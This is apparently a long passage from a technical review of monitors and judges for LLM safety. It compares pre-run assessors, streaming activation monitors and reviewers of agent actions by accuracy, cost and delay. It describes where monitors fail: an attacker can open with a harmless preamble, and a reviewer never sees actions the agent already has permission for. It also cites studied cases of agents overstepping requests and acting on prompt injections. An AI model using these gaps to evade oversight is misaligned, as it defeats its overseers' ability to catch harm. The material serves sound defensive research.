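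Better information about the input can help an assessor as much as seeing the output. PopQA, one of the six datasets, contains questions about people and things, with a measure of how popular each one is. In an exploratory test on PopQA, adding this measure to simple features of the question raised a question-only classifier's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.795. This gain of 0.107 is larger than the 0.067 that Azizi's per-pair classifiers gained from 50 generated answers, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the labels and training data differ from those in the table. A hospital could try something similar by giving the assessor a count of how often its pharmacists dispense a drug, on the theory that the assistant makes more mistakes about rare drugs.

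### Why the studies differ

The scores are not comparable across the three studies. Mishra and colleagues report AUPRC on a test set where 3.6% of cases were failures, while Yeom and colleagues report AUROC. In Azizi's data, about a third of the questions ended in failure, so the question-only classifier's AUPRC of 0.51 is a far weaker result than LAYA's 0.51 from prompts alone.

Even so, the pattern makes sense, because factual errors depend heavily on the question. Azizi trained classifiers on one model's failures and used them to predict another model's failures on the same questions, and the AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. Harmful responses depend much more on which model answers, so the output adds more information to a check that has no information about the model.

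The amount of chance left in the label also affects the comparison. Azizi's label covers 50 attempts, which averages out most of the chance and brings the label close to a fixed property of the model and the question, and this favours the assessor. A label for a single sampled response keeps all of the chance, and only a check that reads the response can tell whether that attempt succeeded.

The pre-run checks also used different inputs. Yeom and colleagues' probe used the subject model's activations, which may already contain most of the answer. The classifiers in the other two studies had only text and had to learn from past results how the model was likely to respond to it. An operator who compares a probe before the run with a text classifier after it is therefore changing both the timing and the input.

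The fairest test uses one set of fresh requests and one subject, with labels from people or an answer key. The operator trains the assessor on inputs alone and the judge on inputs with outputs, using the same training cases for both. Sampling each request several times also lets the operator estimate E[q(1 − q)], where q is a request's probability of failure. This estimate shows how much of the assessor's error is avoidable. For a request with f failures in n runs, f(n − f) / (n(n − 1)) estimates q(1 − q) without bias. Three failures in ten runs give 0.233.

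### How much of the output a check needs

Checking only part of the output can give much of the advantage of judging all of it. Mishra and colleagues tested their trained classifiers on progressively longer openings of each response, adding 10% at a time. Four of the five classifiers got most of their improvement from the first 10%. Llama Guard needed more of the response. Its AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with the first 30% and 0.885 with the complete response. They kept the threshold that was best for complete responses, so a monitor tuned for short openings may achieve higher precision and recall on them than the study measured.

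The opening of a response is so informative because a model that is about to refuse usually begins by refusing, and one that is about to comply often begins by agreeing. In the terms of the derivation, the first few words reveal the result of a random draw, which can't be determined from the prompt.

Mishra and colleagues tested only fixed openings and did not run a monitor from start to finish, so the results don't yet show how a working monitor would perform. An operator would have to set checkpoints in tokens rather than as percentages of the response, because the response's final length is unknown while the model is still writing. Each extra checkpoint also adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten checks each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless responses and their errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly stop about 18% in total. The actual total would be lower, because successive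 checks read mostly the same text, but it would still exceed 2%. Mishra and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about the monitor could ask for a harmless preamble first.

Text guards trained on complete responses can misclassify partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues avoided this by training their streaming monitor on 29,000 responses with a label for every token. The monitor needed about the first 18% of a response. Qwen3Guard-Stream also scores each token as it arrives.

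Wang and colleagues went further with ForeSight, which predicts from a single token. For each layer of the subject, they trained a linear classifier on the activations after that token and kept only the activations most important to the classifier. They grouped the activations that rose and fell together, averaged each group, and passed the averages from all layers to a small neural network. In one setting, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5%.

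On responses by Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight used the activations after one token and had an F1 between 0.64 and 0.79 on five datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.49–0.69 with the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response, but Wang and colleagues had not retrained it on their labels. A small text classifier that they trained on those labels scored 0.38–0.56, also with ten tokens. The activations after one token therefore seem to contain more information about the labels than the first ten tokens of text do.

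The results for the second subject, Qwen3-8B, look better still but rest on very few failures. The F1 scores appear to be averages over the harmful and harmless classes, which can hide poor recall. On one dataset, the reported accuracy and F1 fit a test set of 94 responses with one harmful response, which ForeSight caught while raising one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.83. On another, they fit 103 responses with three harmful ones, of which ForeSight caught one, for an F1 of 0.75.

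The experiments also don't show whether the first token was needed. Wang and colleagues found that a ForeSight classifier was less accurate on the activations just before the first token, but they had trained it on the activations after that token. The comparison by Mishra and colleagues has the same gap. A classifier trained on the earlier activations would be an assessor, and it might do nearly as well.

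*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the subject's activations at every token and tries to raise the alarm shortly before harmful text begins. It combines three scores into one:

risk = hazard − α × support + β × drift.

*Hazard* estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next few tokens. *Support* estimates whether the response is still safe and helpful, which keeps the monitor from reacting to every emotional conversation. *Drift* measures how far the activations have moved from their values on the prompt, along a direction learned from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The constants α and β set the weight of each part. To avoid alarms over a single odd token, the monitor adds 30% of the current risk to 70% of the previous running value and compares the result with a threshold.

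The monitor has only 387 trainable parameters. On subtle harm in dialogue, its AUROC was 0.71–0.72, compared with 0.68 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On harmful advice, its AUROC was 0.83–0.86, compared with 0.82 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The confidence intervals overlap. These figures use the monitor's running value at the end of the response, so they don't show early detection.

The evidence for early detection comes from prompts that ask for harm outright. With its threshold set to fire on at most 10% of safe examples in the calibration data, *AERIC* raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 47–64% of the prompts in one collection and 68–74% in another, depending on the subject model. These are shares of all the harmful prompts, including any that the subject model refused. An alarm during a refusal would count as a detection, and silence as a miss, even though there was no harmful output to detect. Measuring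 recall would require labelling the responses.

The opening of a response is less useful for detecting wrong answers. If the assistant writes "The highest safe daily dose for this child is" and then a number, the words before the number are the same whether the number is right or wrong. Yeom and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about each next token in 500 answers written as full sentences. On average, uncertainty peaked at the token where the answer began. It was somewhat higher in wrong responses than in right ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. But in individual responses, the most uncertain token was the start of the answer in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%. An operator who wants to check correctness early can ask the subject to state its answer first, though this may make the answer worse on questions that need reasoning.

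### What one safe output leaves open

When a judge passes an output, the verdict gives much more information about that output than about the prompt. The assessor has the advantage on the prompt because its prediction is an estimate of q itself.

If nobody knows which group a request belongs to, each of the 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of being risky before any run. One safe answer from the subject is weak evidence of low risk, even when the judge is never wrong. It lowers the chance that the request is risky only to 7.3%, and the risk of failure on the next run from 3.9% to 3.1%. Ten safe answers in a row would lower the chance that the request is risky to about 0.3%.

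This matters when someone tests a model once per prompt and then deploys it without a judge, and when users can ask again, but not when an operator judges every output before release. A user who generates ten responses to a request with a 30% failure risk has a 97% chance of getting at least one failure.

Very small risks matter at scale. Angell and colleagues note that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, produce about one harmful response a day. They repeatedly sampled responses from five safety-trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows, for each model, the share of the 313 harmful requests that led to at least one harmful response.

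| Model | One answer, most likely tokens | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each gives one answer, but not after 10,000 samples. With few samples, Llama responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen, but from around 1,000 samples per request it responded harmfully to more. Someone concerned about rare failures would therefore have chosen the wrong model after testing only a handful of samples.

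Measuring such risks by sampling alone takes many runs. If a prompt leads to harm once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have a 5% chance of showing it. An operator would need about 30,000 runs of that one prompt without harm to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the subject by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which shifts it away from refusing. They sample responses from the unsafe version, and a judge marks the harmful ones. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

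estimated risk = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version responds harmfully 20% of the time, and the weights of those harmful responses average 1/2,000, the estimate is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The 500 samples would contain about 100 harmful responses instead of probably none.

The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. It varies widely if the two models are too different, because a few responses then have very large weights. To keep them similar, Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities at each token and can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching on 10% of the requests. On most requests, 1,000 samples from the unsafe version gave about the same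 estimate as 10,000 from the original, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

An operator could use these estimates as training labels for an assessor, since a few ordinary runs can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from zero. The assessor would still have to account for wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasing can change the risk of a request by several orders of magnitude, so a measured risk applies only to the exact wording tested. Risk across a set of requests is easier to predict. From the estimates for a set of test requests, the researchers could forecast both the average and the worst risk on requests they had not tested.

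The method needs a model whose activations the operator can change and whose token probabilities they can read, which rules out most closed models. It also counts the judge's false alarms as failures. When real failures are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them, so people have to read the flagged responses, starting with those with the largest weights.

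## Counting cost and delay

A judge can catch more failures than an assessor and still be the worse choice, because it needs a finished run for every request and then adds a cost of its own. Let c_s be the cost of running the subject once, c_a the cost of the assessor and c_j the cost of the judge. If the assessor rejects a share r of requests, the average compute cost per request is

c_a + (1 − r) × c_s with an assessor, and

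c_s + c_j with a judge on every output.

An assessor therefore saves compute if c_a is less than r × c_s. If it rejects 3% of requests, it has to use less than 3% of the compute of a subject's run. The assessors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* ranged from a random forest to a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. The random forest would meet that limit for almost any subject, but the language model might not unless the subject were much larger or wrote long answers. A judge of finished outputs never saves compute, so it has to stop enough failures to justify the compute it uses.

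### Pricing the errors

Let v be the value of a correct answer and h the harm from releasing a wrong one. Suppose a check stops k failures for every correct answer it stops by mistake, so a precision of 80% means k = 4. For each correct answer lost, an assessor then avoids k + 1 runs and k wrong answers. If it loses a correct answer on a share e of all requests, it pays when

e × [(k + 1) × c_s + k × h − v] > c_a.

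A judge that withholds whatever it flags stops the same kinds of error but saves no runs, so it pays when

e × [k × h − v] > c_j.

If wrong answers do no harm, h is zero and the benefit of such a judge can never exceed its cost. It can if the system generates a new answer after each flag, because a correct answer may then replace a wrong one. When a share R of attempts end in a release, each released answer costs (c_s + c_j) / R on average. A false alarm then leads to another attempt instead of the loss of v, which makes regeneration attractive when answers are valuable and runs are cheap.

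The calculation also changes if a person answers the rejected requests. The operator then loses no correct answers but pays the person's fee, m, for every rejection. Running the subject on a request with failure risk p costs c_s + p × h on average, so rejecting is cheaper when p is above (m − c_s) / h. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as sending the question to a human, the threshold is 5% when runs are free, as before, and 4.5% when a run costs a tenth as much as the human.

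### The break-even point for the data-wrangling rule

Zhou and colleagues' strict rule saved 5,340 calls to GPT-3 and lost 226 correct answers, or one for every 23.6 calls saved. On compute alone, the rule is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth less than about 24 calls. The assessor itself uses too little compute to matter.

In 2022, the largest GPT-3 model cost 6 cents per 750 words. A 75-word call would have cost 0.6 cents, making the break-even value 14 cents. Reformatting a date by hand might take ten seconds, worth about 6 cents at $20 an hour, so the rule would have saved money. A correct dose is worth far more than 14 cents to a pharmacist, so the cost of the call would be a poor reason to reject the question.

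Even for dates, 24 calls is probably too high, because the records cover four sizes of GPT-3 with different prices. The smallest model was right 52% of the time and the largest 69%, so a disproportionate share of the rejected calls probably went to the cheaper models.

The break-even value of a correct answer is higher when wrong answers cause harm. The rule also stopped 5,114 wrong answers, or 22.6 for every correct one lost. If finding and repairing a wrong answer costs as much as ten calls, the rule has a net benefit as long as a correct answer is worth less than 250 calls. This benefit shrinks quickly when the subject rarely fails, as the table shows by changing only the failure rate and keeping the rule's recall (46%) and false-positive rate (1.6%) fixed.

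| Failure rate | Failures stopped per correct answer lost | Break-even value if wrong answers do no harm | Break-even value if each wrong answer costs 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (as measured) | 22.6 | 24 calls | 250 calls |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.1 calls | 35 calls |
| 3% | 0.9 | 1.9 calls | 10 calls |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.3 calls | 4.1 calls |

At a failure rate of 3%, the rule stops more correct answers than wrong ones. A recalibrated assessor would reject fewer requests as the subject improved, which would limit the losses but also reduce the savings.

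### When a judge is worth its price

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 39 expected failures, the choice depends on v and h. The ideal assessor saves 100 runs, stops 30 failures and loses 70 correct answers. The better judge stops 35 failures and loses 19 correct answers. If judging an output costs 0.3 times as much as a run, about the price of one check in Watts and Sokol's mathematics test, judging all 1,000 outputs costs as much as 300 extra runs.

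If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, using the assessor saves 100 runs but loses the value of 40 correct answers, so it is worth using only if a correct answer is worth less than 2.5 runs. Using the judge adds the value of 16 correct answers but takes 300 runs, so it is worth using only if a correct answer is worth more than about 19 runs. Between those values, the operator does best with no check. If a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as a correct one is valuable, both checks are worth using, and the judge is better if a correct answer is worth more than about 2.6 runs.

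### Measured times and prices

The times below come from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). All the checks test for harm, and none predicts wrong answers.

| Check | Parameters | Time per input | Conditions | Source |
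|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe sharing the subject's pass | Mostly 0.5–1.3 billion (subject) | 4 ms extra | Laptop GPU (RTX 3070 Mobile) | Llorente-Saguer |
| Same probe with its own pass | Mostly 0.5–1.3 billion (subject) | 26 ms | Laptop GPU (RTX 3070 Mobile) | Llorente-Saguer |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 50 ms | RTX 3090 | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 74 ms | RTX 3090 | Llorente-Saguer |
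| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 90 ms | RTX 3090 | Llorente-Saguer |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | – | 3.4 ms | 32-core server, no GPU | Majhi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 48.5 ms | A100 | Majhi and colleagues |
| REALGUARD | 8 billion | 57 ms | Batches of eight | Liu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 792 ms | Batches of eight | Liu and colleagues |

The 4 ms and 50–90 ms figures come from different hardware and models of different sizes, so they can't be compared directly. The checks also caught different shares of harmful prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 80% of harmful ones, WildGuard 99.6%, Llama Guard 93%, and ShieldGemma, the slowest of the four, 30%.

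Times for the same guard vary between studies too. Liu and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 at 29 ms and WildGuard at 74 ms, but WildGuard was the faster of the two in Llorente-Saguer's test. Liu and colleagues processed eight inputs at once and report a time per input. If they divided the time for a batch by eight, a single user would wait longer than the listed time.

The comparison within their study is more reliable. GuardReasoner writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, while REALGUARD reasons in a few internal steps without writing them out. REALGUARD was 14 times as fast, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.0. Liu and colleagues also continued training GuardReasoner in two ways, with written reasoning and with labels alone. Written reasoning raised the average F1 by 0.5–0.7 points for the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and lowered it by 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter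 model. The label-only versions started from models that had already learned from written reasoning, so the test may understate its value in training. The results do suggest that an operator can often do without written reasoning when the model is giving verdicts.

An operator who needs reasons for an audit can get them after the verdict. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that gives its verdict on text after a median of 65 ms and then explains it. REALGUARD explains its verdict only on request, which takes its 8-billion-parameter version another 245 ms.

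Small guards are cheap to run. Majhi and colleagues calculate the cost in dollars per million requests by multiplying the machine's hourly price by the milliseconds per request and dividing by 3.6. The linear classifier costs less than $0.20 per million prompts, and the fine-tuned Gemma model costs $13.54. The Gemma figure is probably too low, because they timed the model on an A100 but used the price of a machine with a slower GPU. False alarms can cost more than the guard itself. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of a million harmless requests and each answer is worth one cent, the operator loses $200.

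In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured whole systems instead of single checks. They ran eleven defences with six open-weight models on a server with eight A6000 GPUs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary user requests. The latencies appear to be in seconds.

| Defence | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.48 | 3,005 J |
| Llama Guard on the output | 12.41 | 2,988 J |
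| Self-Exam (the subject checks its own output) | 13.95 | 3,360 J |
| Self-Defend (the subject examines the request first) | 13.47 | 3,259 J |
| SmoothLLM (repeated runs on altered prompts) | 75.18 | 17,883 J |

Llama Guard can't have made the system faster, so the delay it added was too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. On the four other models with results for it, latency rose by 0.5–2.4%. The number of tokens the system writes explains most of the differences. Both the unprotected model and SmoothLLM used about 25 ms and 6 J per output token, but SmoothLLM wrote six times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues advise using the figures only for relative comparisons, since absolute values depend on how an operator serves the model.

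The defence that uses the least compute may still lose useful answers. Self-Defend added 8% to the latency and reduced the share of unsafe requests that Llama accepted from 7.5% to 1.5%, but it raised full refusals of ordinary safe requests from 1.6% to 4.4%. If compute rises in line with latency, the loss from those extra refusals outweighs the extra compute once an answer is worth the compute of about three runs.

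### What the user waits for

A check before the run delays the first token by the check's full duration, unless the system starts the subject model at the same time and cancels it after a rejection. Whether this hides the delay depends on prompt length. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured an unprotected model's time to first token as 104 ms for a 1,000-token prompt and 25 ms for a 128-token prompt. An assessor that takes 50 ms would finish in time for the long prompt but delay the first token for the short one by 25 ms. Running both at once also wastes some compute on every rejected request.

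Judging finished text causes a much longer delay because the text must be written first, and the same model took 19.3 seconds to write 1,024 tokens. The system can hold back the whole response for that long, or stream it and risk showing the user text that the judge later rejects.

Checking one sentence at a time avoids most of the wait. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, the system holds each sentence in a buffer and releases it after a check, while the subject writes the next one. Suppose a response has ten sentences of 20 tokens, the subject writes a token every 20 ms, and each check takes 50 ms. Leaving out the time to read the prompt, the delays are:

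| When the system checks | First text appears | Response complete |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.02 s | 4.00 s |
| After the whole response | 4.05 s | 4.05 s |
| After each sentence, pausing the subject | 0.45 s | 4.50 s |
| After each sentence, while the subject continues | 0.45 s | 4.05 s |

Parallel checking adds no further delay as long as each check takes less time than the subject takes to write a sentence. It requires ten checks instead of one, so the total compute is c_s + 10 × c_j, minus the compute saved by stopping bad responses early. That saving is small when failures are rare. If 3.6% of responses are harmful and the monitor stops each one after a fifth of its text, the subject writes only 2.9% less text overall.

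More checks also bring more false alarms. Yu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter guard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences but flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. An operator who stops every flagged response would therefore lose about one in 14 safe responses.

Some systems release tokens immediately and run the guard in parallel, so more tokens may reach the user before the guard decides. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this exposure by dividing the guard's time per decision by the subject model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the guard decides before the next token is written. Between 1 and 2, roughly one more token may reach the user. If the guard takes 50 ms and the subject writes a token every 20 ms, the ratio is 2.5, so about two more tokens could reach the user. If faster hardware cuts the subject's time to 5 ms, the ratio rises to 10 and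 about nine more tokens get through.

To avoid such leaks, the *ADTGuard* monitor delays the first token by 22–26 ms, whatever the prompt length, and increases the total time by about 12%. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token arrives after 127 ms instead of 104 ms, which few users would notice.

### Costs before the first request

An assessor needs evaluation records from the model it assesses, and each record requires a run and a label. Zhou and colleagues trained on 194,000 records, but they reused earlier test results instead of running the models themselves. Their rule avoided 21.5% of calls. At that rate, if all calls cost the same, an operator who had to generate the records would need to screen about 900,000 requests to avoid as many calls as were used to build the training set.

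A new model doesn't always need a full set of records. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes each new model by its results on a small set of reference questions and gives those results to an assessor trained on the results of earlier models. With 100 reference questions and the same rejection rate, the operator would recover the cost of the new runs after about 470 requests. But the assessors' predictions became much less accurate on questions unlike those in the training data, so the operator may still need records from the actual task.

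Training a check can take little data or money. Llorente-Saguer's probes needed 100 labelled examples of each class. Liu and colleagues used about 120 GPU-hours for one training run of their largest guard, or about $240 at $2 per GPU-hour. That estimate excludes preparing the training data and tuning the settings.

The largest initial cost of a judge may be paying people to check it. Estimating a recall of 90% to within about six percentage points requires 100 known failures. If 3.6% of outputs fail, people have to label about 2,800 random outputs to find them. At one minute per output and $30 an hour, this takes 46 hours and costs about $1,400. That adds 0.14 cents per request over a million requests, but 14 cents per request over 10,000, which is probably far more than the judge costs to run.

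## Checking agents before the task, before the action and after the run

A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent carries out its own actions, so it can do damage during a run, before there is a finished output to judge. However, a proposed action, such as the shell commands that Althoubi checks, is also an output, and a judge can read it before it takes effect.

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge the duplicate records in its customer database. Two of the records look like duplicates but belong to a father and son who share a name and an address. The agent moves the son's orders to the father's record and then proposes to delete the son's. The company can check for this mistake at three points:

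| Checkpoint | What a check can see | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The request and past results on similar tasks | Nothing has happened yet |
| Proposed action | Also the results of earlier actions and the exact command | The deletion has not happened, but the orders have already moved |
| Completed run | Every action, its result and the final state of the database | Whatever a backup can restore, but not an email telling the son that his account is closed |

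An assessor predicts failures before the task, while a judge checks the agent before an action and after the run. The assessor may have learned that merging records often goes wrong, but the request doesn't mention the father and son. Before the action, a judge that reads the proposed deletion can stop it if the agent has already looked up both birth dates. After the run, a judge has the most evidence but can only help with repairs.

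### Forecasting success from the task description

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) describes 20 tasks that testers gave to Devin, a software agent. Devin failed 14, completed three and had unclear results on the other three. The testers could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, but with only three successes and 14 failures, they had little chance of finding one. The AUROC of a random forecast on a sample that small has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even a fairly good forecast would have been hard to tell from luck.

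Studies with thousands of results have since found that failures are partly predictable. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from exam design, to give each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The probability of success is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). They estimated β for new tasks from a language model's ratings of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from Python projects, ratings of the issue text alone gave an AUROC of 0.786. Adding the code repository, the tests and the reference solution raised it to about 0.84, but an operator with a new task has no reference solution.

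Differences between agents inflate these scores, as they did in the data-wrangling test. Predicting each agent's average success rate, without reading the task, scored 0.718. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecast for a single agent on 6,306 coding tasks. The forecast used the issue text and repository name, and reached an AUROC of only 0.616.

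Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, avoided the problem by measuring how well forecasts rank tasks within the same benchmark. Over 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, their best forecast had a rank correlation of 0.399 with measured difficulty, and 0.225 on benchmarks absent from the training data. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the forecast would put two tasks in the right order about 64% of the time, or about 58% on the unseen benchmarks.

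They estimate that the forecast takes about 40,000 tokens per task, compared with 100,000 for a run. It would save a lot of compute for a benchmark designer who would otherwise run every task ten times. An operator who runs each task once would have to reject more than 40% of tasks to save any, assuming every token takes the same compute.

Simple features of the task don't help much in predicting failure. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), every agent failed the same 55 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all of them solved another 29. Of 90 features, only five were significantly related to the results at the 5% level. Without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce four or five.

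The finding about Devin therefore no longer holds in its strong form. Forecasts are good enough for deciding which tasks a human should look at first, but usually too weak to justify refusing a task outright.

### Predicting which attempt will fail

A forecast of difficulty also can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecast that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But within either task, the AUROC is 0.50 because all ten attempts get the same score.

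In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' main collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs used to calculate the overall AUROC involve different tasks or different models. A monitor can therefore score well just by recognising hard tasks. When the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that read the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

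Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same in 147,002 runs by coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, agents had already run a test in 88% of the active runs in the main collection and edited code in 33%, but a language model fine-tuned as a monitor had a within-task AUROC of 0.50. The two studies share a co-author and one collection of runs, so they are not fully independent, but Srinivasan and colleagues also tested three other combinations of model and agent software.

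Other sources of information have not solved the problem. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that probes on an agent's activations could predict the outcome of a code edit better than chance up to 25 steps ahead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on runs from the same collection to predict final success, but early in the run these probes were also weak within a task. Asking the model to estimate its own chance of success doesn't help much either. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three-quarters. It fell more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

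Such weak signals don't justify stopping a run early. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84–0.93. Srinivasan and colleagues found that continuing a run solved more tasks at a lower average cost than starting afresh in 216 of 224 configurations. The signal sometimes improves later in a run. Its AUROC reached 0.65 after 20 turns for agents built on Llama 3 models, but stayed at 0.50 for a stronger Qwen agent.

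A forecast of whether an agent will solve its task is most useful for deciding which tasks to attempt and which model to use. A judge can look for a harmful action directly, without forecasting how the run will end.

### How many actions to review at once

A judge can approve actions one at a time or several together. Reviewing several costs less per action and gives the judge more context. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests whether it also improves the judge's decisions. The paper starts from correct plans for a retail assistant that handles customers' orders, and for AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate through code.

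In each plan they replaced one *write*, an action that changes stored data, with a wrong write that the system would accept. Half of the replacements got a detail wrong, such as the item a customer wanted in exchange. Another 30% made changes that nobody had requested, and 20% affected a different customer's data. The judge read a sequence of one, two, three, five or eight actions ending in the write, and approved or rejected it. It assessed the correct and altered versions in separate calls.

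For retail tasks, the table shows the shares of altered sequences (recall) and correct ones (false-positive rate) that each judge rejected.

| Actions reviewed | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% / 3% | 96% / 10% | 95% / 17% | 77% / 42% |
| 2 | 100% / 19% | 100% / 29% | 97% / 30% | 80% / 19% |
| 3 | 100% / 32% | 99% / 55% | 97% / 63% | 90% / 55% |
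| 5 | 100% / 74% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% | 92% / 81% |
| 8 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 97% / 94% |

Recall was highest with the longest sequence, but with eight actions the three newer models also rejected every correct sequence, so their verdicts were useless. Han and colleagues therefore subtract the false-positive rate from recall, so a judge that rejects everything scores zero. By that measure, all six judges in the study did best with one or two actions in both kinds of task.

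AppWorld was harder. Even with one action, the false-positive rate was 31% for Claude, 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for DeepSeek, and with eight actions the rates were 70–79%. The retail figures are uncertain because there were only 31 correct sequences. Claude's 3% is one false alarm in those 31, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%.

Much of the problem comes from missing information, because a judge reviewing a batch can't see the results of actions that haven't run yet. When Han and colleagues gave Llama the results that the earlier actions would have produced, its false-positive rate for eight actions fell from 94% to 29% in retail. In AppWorld, this removed only 38% of the rise in the false-positive rate. The company with the customer database would have the same problem if it reviewed the birth-date lookup and the deletion together, because the judge would have to decide without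 knowing the dates.

It is therefore better to let harmless lookups run and check each write just before it happens, using all the results so far. Reviewing actions one at a time uses more tokens, about 790 per action compared with 217 when a judge reviews eight at a time, based on the study's token counts. In retail, Llama did better with two actions at a time than with one, so operators should test both.

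If only 1% of writes are wrong, Claude's single-action rates give a precision of about 24% in retail and 3% in AppWorld. Precision may be higher in practice, because Llama rejected correct actions about a third as often when an agent drafted them as when they came from the prepared plans.

### OpenAI's review of risky actions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask permission to do anything else, so only some actions need review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes *Auto-review* mode, in which a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it denies a request, it gives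 a reason, and Codex can look for a safer method or ask the user.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

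The sample doesn't show that the reviewer catches dangerous actions. In a separate test, it approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If those requests were all harmless, the reviewer wrongly denies about 0.9% of harmless requests, which is six or seven out of 720. Those mistakes would account for nearly all the denials in the sample.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, for instance by doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections, but the rate fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

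The false-positive rate is far lower than in AppWorld partly because the two checks use different definitions of failure. OpenAI's reviewer is meant to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm, whereas Han and colleagues' judges had to reject any write that didn't match the request. A reviewer using OpenAI's definition might allow a small mistake in a customer's order.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation also notes that the reviewer sees only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross the boundary. If the agent already has permission to delete customer records, the reviewer doesn't see the deletions. To have them reviewed, the company would have to require approval for deletions, but it could leave lookups unrestricted.

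### Grading completed runs

After a run, a judge can help people decide which cases to investigate first. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models on this task. Each model read whole coding sessions and rated the severity of a given type of failure from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). To create the 2,904 sessions, a language model inserted five types of failure into real ones: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems.

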